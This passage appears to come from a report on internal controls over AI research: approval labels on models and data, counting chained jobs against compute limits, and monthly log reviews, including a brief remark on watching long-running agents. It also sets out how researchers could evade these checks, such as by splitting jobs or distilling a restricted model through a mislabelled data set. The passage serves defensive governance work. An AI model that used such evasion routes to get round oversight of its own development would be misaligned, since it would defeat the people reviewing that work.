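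Accumulation across different jobs is harder to catch. One researcher might collect reports of software flaws to train a bug detector. A second might build a tool that runs code automatically, and a third might improve a model's ability to plan long tasks. Each job could be harmless on its own, but a model that combined all three might be good at breaking into computers, and nobody would have tested the combination.

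The company can label every saved model, data set and tool with the approval it was made under. A job that combines items from two approvals would then need its own review. With the labels, the company would detect a researcher putting the three pieces together, even if that researcher didn't know where they came from.

A reviewer should also read each team's log as a whole once a month. For long-running agents, OpenAI recommends asking "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" as well as whether each action is allowed. The same question works for a sequence of experiments. The answer depends on the reviewer's judgement, though, and labels cannot track an idea that a researcher remembers from one project and uses in another.

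### Researchers can split work to stay in scope

Any limit on a single job gives researchers a reason to split their work into smaller jobs. Under the sample approval's limit of 500 chip-hours, a researcher could train a model for 450 chip-hours, save it, and start another 450-chip-hour job from the saved copy. After five jobs the model would have had 2,250 chip-hours of training, although each job was within the limit.

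The approval should therefore count all jobs that continue from the same saved model as one. The second job would bring the total to 900 hours and need review. This rule also covers a run that fails and restarts, since the restart continues the same experiment. To be fair to researchers, the company could leave out hours spent repeating work lost in a crash.

Researchers could also divide a project between teams so that each part fits a different standing approval. The labels on saved models and data would reveal this if the parts were combined on the company's systems. The monthly size limit also offers some protection, because a large project would use up the allowance a team needs for its ordinary work.

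A determined researcher could still get round these rules by saving a restricted model's written answers as an ordinary data set, with a false description, and training a new model on them. The new model would gain some of the restricted model's abilities without sharing any of its files. A five-minute screen would probably miss this, though audits might find the false description later, and the threat of losing access to the company's computers might deter people.

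The company can at least reduce the temptation by answering quickly, since a researcher who expects to wait two days has much less reason to split a project than one who expects to wait two months. In the invented example, the first hybrid's four reviewers handle about three flagged experiments per working day, so a two-day answer is realistic if the flags arrive evenly. If a backlog builds up, the company should hire another reviewer before it considers widening the standing approvals.
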